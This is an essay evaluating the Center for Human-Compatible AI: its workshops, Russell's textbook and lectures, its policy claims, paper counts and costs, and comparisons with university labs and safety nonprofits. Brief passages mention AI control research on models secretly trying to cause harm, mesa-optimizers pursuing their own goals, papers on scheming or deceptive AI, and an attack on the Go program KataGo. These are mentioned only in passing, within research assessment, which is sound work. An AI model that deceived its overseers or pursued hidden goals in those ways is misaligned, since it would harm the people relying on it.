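
### Workshops, books and advice to governments

CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. Moving online because of the pandemic made the 2020 workshop cheaper to attend, but that doesn't fully explain the growth. Russell reported more than 200 people at the 2023 workshop, which was held in person on the California coast.

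A little over half of the participants in 2020 said they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That would be a large effect for a two- or three-day event, but CHAI chose participants largely on the recommendation of earlier ones, so many were already interested in the subject, and people tend to be generous when their hosts ask whether an event was useful.

The workshops may also have helped other universities start their own programs. Four Toronto researchers who attended in 2020 were preparing a proposal that year for an institute for AI safety and governance, which would cost $12 million to $24 million. CHAI hoped that staying in touch with such people would lead to more centers.

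Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* reached people who never came to a workshop. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, and its team had summarized almost 1,500 papers. The newsletter was probably more useful to a new researcher than most individual papers, because AI safety work was scattered across conferences, blogs and forums.

Russell's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has a much larger audience. According to CHAI, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it in 2020. The fourth edition, published that year, explains the danger of giving machines fixed goals and includes much of CHAI's technical work. Russell and his co-author, Peter Norvig, had made the book a standard text long before CHAI existed. But CHAI's research gave them new material on safety for ordinary computer science students, although some teachers surely skip those parts.

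Russell made the same argument to the general public in *Human Compatible* (2019). Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, wrote that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns." Publishers pick the most flattering comments, but Pearl is the sort of eminent researcher Open Philanthropy hoped a center would win over. In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures. CHAI said the audience was in the tens of millions.

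Russell had been warning about AI for years before he had a center, so he would probably have written and lectured about it anyway. The gift may have let him do more, because staff at CHAI and BERI could handle travel, events and press requests.

CHAI's claims about policy are the hardest to check. The 2023 report lists dozens of meetings and speeches, including a meeting at 10 Downing Street, others with the staff of US senators, and several with officials at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. These show that officials wanted to hear from Russell, but not that they changed their minds. The report's summary also makes at least one contact sound more important than the details do. It says Russell engaged with members of Congress including Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, but the list of meetings mentions only Schumer's staff.

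The report says Russell was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament's 2023 draft put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms in that category, but negotiators removed them before the EU adopted the law in 2024.

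## Comparison with department groups and independent nonprofits

From 2016 to 2020, CHAI was one of the four largest producers of technical AI safety papers, along with DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). That is a good result for a center of its size, but a donor can't tell from it whether the same money would have achieved more in one professor's lab or at an independent nonprofit, because the methods for counting papers favor some kinds of organization over others.

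### Counting papers

The ranking comes from Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as a whole. To help donors compare organizations, Riedel and Deibel collected about 360 papers from 17 groups with a declared interest in safety. They asked the groups for lists of their work and searched review articles for more. The groups included the four above, BERI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit.

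Riedel and Deibel split credit for a paper equally among those of the 17 organizations that contributed to it, regardless of which did most of the work. A paper by a CHAI student and a DeepMind researcher counts as half a paper for each organization. If it also acknowledges funding from BERI, each of the three gets a third. Acknowledging BERI therefore reduces CHAI's credit, but adding a Stanford co-author doesn't, because Stanford isn't one of the 17. BERI doesn't ask researchers to acknowledge its help, so its total is too low.

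MIRI isn't among the top four, partly because it had begun keeping most of its research private by default. Apart from blog posts, its only 2020 entries in the database were papers that had already been circulating for several years. One of them, "Cheating Death in Damascus," is about how to make decisions when someone can predict them. It was available by 2017 and came out in a journal in 2020.

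Department groups do worst, since none of them is on the list. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs one at Berkeley, pointed this out in the comments. He admitted to being biased, but his example is convincing. The database included a 2019 paper that Dan Hendrycks wrote with DeepMind co-authors, but left out one he wrote without them that year, which had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019.

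Riedel replied that the database was a side project, and that asking organizations for their papers was the quickest way to find them. He added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review, because he thought people would have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail that test too. If he is right, CHAI's high rank partly reflects its name, because a robot learning paper that would be seen as robotics at a neighboring lab looks like safety research when it comes from a center for human-compatible AI.

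The database also contains some papers from outside the 17 groups. For 2019 it has 73 technical papers from the safety organizations and 19 from everyone else. For 2020 it has 50 from the safety organizations, a drop Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain, and 32 from everyone else. They searched for outside papers much less thoroughly, so the counts of those papers are best read as minimums.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers later years with a very different method. It reports on all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 on. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety.

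| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety papers as a fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 1 in 300 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 1 in 141 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 1 in 151 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1 in 104 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1 in 66 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 1 in 24 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 1 in 16 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 1 in 12 |

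A second pass used the full texts to assign each paper to the known safety organization that seemed to have led it. MATS, a nonprofit program that pairs junior researchers with mentors, had the most papers with 48, followed by Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. CHAI was not in the top three, so by this measure it led at most 42 papers in eight years, less than 2 percent of the total.

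That is a long way from fourth place or better, and much of the gap comes from the method. For 2019, one count has 92 technical safety papers and the other has nine. The conference count leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and smaller conferences. In CHAI's 2020 progress report, Russell singled out seven technical papers from 2019. Only three appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Two were at robotics meetings, one at a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, and one in a logic journal.

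The counts also depend on the rules for picking a lead organization. MATS gets credit for a paper that mentions it only in the acknowledgments, while a company gets credit only if it led the work. If any affiliation were enough, Google DeepMind would have 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. A paper by a CHAI student who lists only "UC Berkeley" as an affiliation and doesn't acknowledge the center would not count toward CHAI's total.

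Counting whole universities gives another ranking. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had produced the most articles related to AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Carnegie Mellon first when counting only highly cited articles. Neither Carnegie Mellon nor Stanford had a gift-funded alignment center on CHAI's scale, so most of their articles probably came from department groups.

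### What a paper costs

CHAI's 2023 report lists 32 papers by its students in the year to April 2023. The center's main grant from Open Philanthropy averaged about $2.4 million a year, or about $75,000 a paper.

But the $2.4 million is what CHAI received, and it was spending much less. It spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept its spending well below plan, and it expected to spend about $1.75 million in 2022. Spending at the 2022 level would bring the cost down to $55,000 a paper.

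The center's budget also covers only part of the cost. Berkeley, BERI and the professors' grants pay for much of the rest. If the total were $4 million, which is only a guess, each paper would cost $125,000. If CHAI deserved only half the credit for the average paper because of co-authors elsewhere, that would double to $250,000. The cost per paper could therefore be anywhere from $55,000 to $250,000. None of these figures accounts for the papers by CHAI's professors and postdocs, or for the training the same money gave the students who wrote the other 32.

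CHAI has spent slowly enough that it may still be funded by its 2021 renewal. At the end of 2021 it had about $11 million in cash and pledges, which would last until early 2028 at $1.75 million a year. If the center grew, the money could be running out about now.

Calculated the same way, MIRI's cost per paper would be too high to be meaningful. It spent about $7.5 million in 2020, more than four times as much as CHAI, and released almost no new formal papers. A donor who believed in MIRI's secret research could reasonably have ignored this. But in December 2020 MIRI announced that the research projects it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Most of its engineers then left. In this case the lack of papers was a sign of poor results, though donors could not have known that while the work was secret.

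The Alignment Research Center, a small theory nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, cost far less. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a grant of $1.25 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in November 2022, after an earlier one that March. Per year, the November grant is about a quarter of CHAI's renewal. The center looks for alignment techniques that would work with existing machine learning methods and keep working as systems become more capable. It has published much of its thinking as long online reports, which neither count would include.

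Another approach is to compare the groups' research resources. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* suggests funding and full-time staff as a rough guide. The table lists both for the groups most often compared with CHAI. The staff numbers are rough estimates for 2025, mostly from the groups' websites, and a dash means no figure.

| Group | Type | Money | Technical safety researchers |
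|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Center | $1.25 million spent in 2021 | 10 |
| Steinhardt's lab, Berkeley | Department group | $0.86 million a year, for computing only | 9 |
| Hadfield-Menell's group, MIT | Department group | — | 10 |
| MIRI | Nonprofit | About $7.5 million spent in 2020 | 10, until 2024 |
| Alignment Research Center | Nonprofit | $0.63 million a year from one grant | 4 |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | $36 million grant | 10 |
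| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | — | 15 |

The money column mixes spending and grants from different years, so it can't be used to compare the groups' efficiency. In the staff column, the estimate of ten people working on technical safety at CHAI seems low for a center that had roughly 25 doctoral students in 2020, unless most of them were working on something else. If the estimate is about right, CHAI now has no more people working on technical safety than a single professor's lab.

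Department groups cost donors relatively little because the university already employs the professor. Nine doctoral students would cost roughly $594,000 a year at the Berkeley rate of about $66,000 each. Steinhardt's lab gets more than that for computing alone. Open Philanthropy could pay for one expensive item and leave Berkeley and other funders to cover much of the rest. A new nonprofit has to pay all of its own costs, including accounting.

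But a department group needs a professor whom someone has already trained. Dylan Hadfield-Menell started his MIT group in 2021, shortly after finishing his doctorate at CHAI. The group's papers don't count toward CHAI's total, although the group might not exist without CHAI. A donor comparing costs in 2023 would have seen a center with a multimillion-dollar gift and a cheap, productive lab at MIT, and could easily have missed that the center had trained the lab's professor.

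### A theorem that changed employers

Andrew Critch worked on his bounded version of Löb's theorem at both an independent nonprofit and a university center. Researchers at MIRI conjectured the result, and Critch first developed it there. It passed peer review after he joined CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

Two computer programs can read each other's code, and each must cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. This rule looks circular, because neither program seems able to prove anything about the other until the other has chosen.

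Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, gets around the circle. Let P be any statement, and let □P mean "P has a proof." The theorem applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic:

if the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P

Now let P be the statement "both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Each program will find the proof and learn from it that the other one cooperates.
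3. Each program therefore cooperates, which makes P true.
4. These steps can themselves be written as a proof of □P → P, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof.

The programs find that proof and cooperate, without either assuming in advance that the other will cooperate. A program that always defects gains nothing from this, because no valid proof can show that it will cooperate, so its opponent defects too.

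Step 2 lets the programs search without limit, but a real program has to stop at some point. Suppose each checks only proofs of up to *k* characters. A proof of P may exist but be too long, in which case both programs defect. Raising *k* doesn't obviously help, because the limit is part of each program's code, so changing it also changes the statement they have to prove.

Critch dealt with this by letting the statement and the limit depend on *k* together. Write p(k) for "both programs cooperate when their limit is *k*," and □ₖ for "has a proof of at most *k* characters." Then, roughly:

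if the system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all large enough *k*, then it can prove p(k) for all large enough *k*

The full theorem allows other limits, provided they grow quickly enough as *k* increases, so two programs with a finite but large enough limit will cooperate. According to Russell's report, this matters because companies and countries will build powerful AI systems separately, and those systems may have to cooperate. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave, so the theorem is far from practical use.

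MIRI and CHAI seem to have contributed different things. MIRI was willing to pay people to work on a strange question that few grant committees would have recognized as computer science. CHAI seems to have helped get the conjecture into a journal, which took technical work because, according to Russell, it was hard to formalize rigorously enough for peer review. This is CHAI's account, but it is plausible, because a nonprofit that mostly posts its results online has less reason to spend months satisfying a referee than a university group, where such papers help people get jobs.

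Critch could do this at CHAI because the center had a research post for him outside the tenure track. In a department group, a professor would have had to fund a logician from a grant meant for other work.

Neither way of counting handles the case well. Riedel and Deibel's rule would give MIRI and CHAI half the credit each if both appeared on the paper, which may be roughly fair, but only by luck. The conference count leaves the theorem out.

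### What each kind of organization does best

Unlike nonprofits, universities can award doctorates. CHAI also seems to attract students. The committee that chooses doctoral students for Berkeley's AI lab noticed more applicants mentioning the center, and in the fall of 2020 a record six new students came to work with Russell and Anca Dragan. CHAI also ran graduate courses, including one in 2020 that Russell taught with two philosophers and an economist. Its students told the center that they learned more from informal contact, such as helping each other and arguing with people in the same building. A large department group can offer some of that contact, though a lab of four people probably can't.

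Nonprofits have partly caught up on training. MATS gives each fellow a mentor and $12,000 worth of computing, and it ranks first in the conference count. A program like this can help someone who already knows machine learning produce a first safety paper within months. It still needs a source of mentors, and it is a poor substitute for five years of doctoral training for someone who wants to become a professor.

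Academic respectability was a large part of CHAI's original purpose. Russell wrote that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them, so the center aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences, with some success. In 2020, a CHAI paper on predicting human behavior won the best technical paper award at the main human-robot interaction conference, where most of the audience presumably had no special interest in AI risk. *The role of academia in AI safety* similarly argued that the field needed machine learning experts more than volunteers and that the work would not get done without academia.

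This advantage matters less now. When conferences accepted nine safety papers a year, a center with a famous director could make the subject look serious. In 2026 they accepted 999, not counting NeurIPS, so a young researcher no longer needs Russell's reputation to publish on safety. CHAI may have contributed to the growth, but the sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT made the behavior of language models a practical problem for everyone in the field.

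Nonprofits are better at moving fast. Resolution, for example, started in June 2026 and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) the following month. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). Resolution plans to use AI models to help prove theorems about alignment, and to test ideas in careful experiments that don't require training very large models.

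According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. The same process took two and a half years for CHAI, though its first conversation came before the funder had made AI a priority. Even so, a university seems very unlikely to agree to host something this size, and find space for it, in six weeks.

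Resolution's grant is nine times the total of CHAI's three direct awards. About a third of it, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The guaranteed $108 million would fund CHAI for 45 years at the yearly rate of its renewal grant. Resolution's grant is also more restricted than CHAI's, whose published terms contain no similar conditions. Resolution depends even more on one donor than CHAI did, because Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

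Resolution wants to hire theorists, which will probably hurt university centers because theorists were one of the few kinds of AI researcher they could hope to keep. It promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms," so a CHAI postdoc who likes proving theorems could now do that for much more money without going to an AI company. On the other hand, Resolution is meant to pass on part of its grant to researchers elsewhere, and some of that could go to university labs. It has existed for about six months and has no output to compare yet. Its announcement contrasts its plans with research at "academic speed," which is a fair complaint about universities but not evidence that Resolution will do better.

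Engineering is another strength of nonprofits. Redwood Research is known for its work on AI control, or how to use a model safely even if it is secretly trying to cause harm. These experiments need people who will build and maintain software for years, and a nonprofit can hire them as permanent staff. CHAI can hire engineers too, but only on short contracts, and it has had to hire some of them through BERI. CHAI worked with MIT and FAR.AI on the attack on the Go program KataGo, which suggests that university centers and nonprofits can be more useful together.

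Nonprofits also have more freedom to work on theory that journals and conferences don't reward. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, only 27 were about agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, which was MIRI's specialty. Nine were about control. More work is done on both subjects than these counts include, since people who study them often publish online instead. But doctoral students who need conference papers to get a job have a reason to choose topics that conferences publish more often.

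Academic publishing can also affect how people describe their work. In 2021 Michael Cohen, then at Oxford and later a postdoc at CHAI, published a paper with two colleagues on how a machine could safely learn by imitating a person. A blog post about the paper explained that the real concern was mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own, but the word doesn't appear in the paper. Reviewers may have had nothing to do with the omission, but someone who read only the paper would have had trouble working out why it mattered for safety.

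*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is harsher. The former trader who wrote it started from about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had an AI model read the roughly 3,000 that were clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. He thinks most are not substantive, because academics get jobs by publishing novel papers that other academics cite, whether or not the papers make AI safer. He was new to the field and relied on the model's summaries, so this is more an impression than a finding. But the incentive he describes is real, and it affects a center's students as much as anyone else's. CHAI's gift lets its students choose their topics, but they still need publications that hiring committees will count.

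### How much does ordinary academia contribute?

A donor has less reason to build centers or nonprofits if professors with no link to any safety organization already do most of the useful work. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* made roughly this case in 2020. It argued that research on making current AI systems reliable or understandable would partly carry over to much more powerful ones. It also argued that academia is so big that even a small useful fraction of its research could match the output of everyone deliberately working on safety.

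The post estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and calculated the relevant fraction as:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and S is the share aimed at making current systems safe (short-term safety). CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety.

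Nobody knows these numbers, but an example shows how the argument works. Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, C is 90 percent, S and CS are both 5 percent, and SL is 10 percent:

relevant share = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0095

That is equivalent to 855 people. The post then assumed that adjacent academic work was 80 percent less useful than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 171 people. According to one review, about 110 researchers had published work on AI safety in 2019. Under these assumptions, ordinary academia would have contributed more than the dedicated field did.

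Most of the argument depends on SL. If SL were 2 percent instead of 10, the figure of 171 would fall to 34. Someone who thinks the problems of very advanced AI are completely different from today's would set SL near zero, and academia's estimated contribution would also be close to zero.

Buck Shlegeris, who later led Redwood Research, gave the post about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. He thought people working on something else were unlikely to solve alignment's core problems by accident. He guessed that the dedicated field did 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. In the example, that would make academia equivalent to 47 people out of 855, a discount of about 94 percent instead of 80. He also said the post's evidence seemed to favor his side. The post listed nine useful ideas from about two decades of academic research, and two from a single year of the dedicated field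 that it described as more significant.

Another commenter objected that almost any cause seems to get plenty of attention if adjacent research counts. Many academics study animals, for example, but few people would conclude from this that animal welfare gets plenty of attention.

The post counted CHAI and FHI as part of the dedicated field and left them out of its academic total. Its argument therefore supports department groups, and a donor who accepts it might reasonably fund professors who already do adjacent work. Shlegeris's position is more favorable to centers. He thought most students doing safety research at universities had advisers with little of interest to say about long-term alignment, a problem that a center like CHAI exists largely to fix.

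The post also predicted that academia would do more safety research over time and eventually dwarf the dedicated groups, and this prediction has held up better than the post's estimate. Since then, the number of safety papers at the big conferences has grown more than a hundredfold, and most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible tie to a safety organization. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work would now be better than adding more researchers and papers.

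But those researchers mostly work on a few topics. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, and methods for training models to behave well account for another 457. Only 34 are about AI systems that scheme or deceive. Some of this reflects what the conferences accept, but it also fits Shlegeris's argument, which predicts that academics will favor safety problems that are already interesting or useful for other reasons. A center or nonprofit now adds most by working on the safety problems that don't attract them.

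### What would the same people have done elsewhere?

*What holds AI safety together* examined 200 AI safety papers and found 1,815 different authors, about nine for every paper, at 363 institutions. With so many people involved, it often makes little sense to ask which organization produced a paper. The affiliations on the first page can also mislead. David Lindner was an intern at CHAI when he led a 2021 paper on how a machine could infer what people want from the state of their surroundings, but his internship appears only in a footnote.

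Even if the credit were clear, a donor would still need to know what would have happened without the money. The writer Larks, whose yearly reviews for donors compared safety organizations, tried to judge this for each paper. In the *2017 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, Larks asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written the same thing anyway. MIRI's work does well on this test because hardly anyone else was likely to do it, while much of CHAI's robotics research does less well. But passing the test doesn't make a paper valuable, since other researchers may have skipped the question because they thought it wasn't worth answering.

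Steinhardt also objected to this kind of test. He accepted that someone would probably have written papers similar to Hendrycks's within about three years, but thought it unreasonable to dismiss research for that reason. Few scientific results are irreplaceable, and getting one three years early can be valuable, especially in a field that changes this quickly. One more safety paper would have raised the conference total by 11 percent in 2019, but by only 0.1 percent in 2026. On this view, CHAI's early papers and those Hadfield-Menell wrote before he had his own group were each worth much more than the same paper would be today.

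Larks also read the papers and judged them, which is slower than counting them but probably the only sensible method. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised this approach and asked which research from 2012 or 2018 had improved anyone's understanding of AI safety. It called such questions "fearsomely difficult" even with years of hindsight.

Researchers who changed employers help somewhat in comparing organizations, because the person stays the same. Critch's theorem suggests that a university center can get a result into a journal that a nonprofit might have left online. Adam Gleave moved in the other direction, from a doctorate at CHAI to running FAR.AI, and kept working on attacks against Go programs. He apparently wanted something a professorship wouldn't have given him, perhaps a larger staff. But people usually move when they expect the new place to suit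 them better, so these cases can't show how a randomly chosen researcher would do.

Hadfield-Menell would probably have written good papers in any strong department, since he was already at Berkeley and working on assistance games before the gift arrived. But a staff scientist like Critch had no professorship to fall back on, and few departments would have created a post for someone who wanted to prove theorems about cooperating programs. The effect on doctoral students is the hardest to judge. Some would have found another adviser and still worked on safety, while others would have written respectable dissertations on something else.
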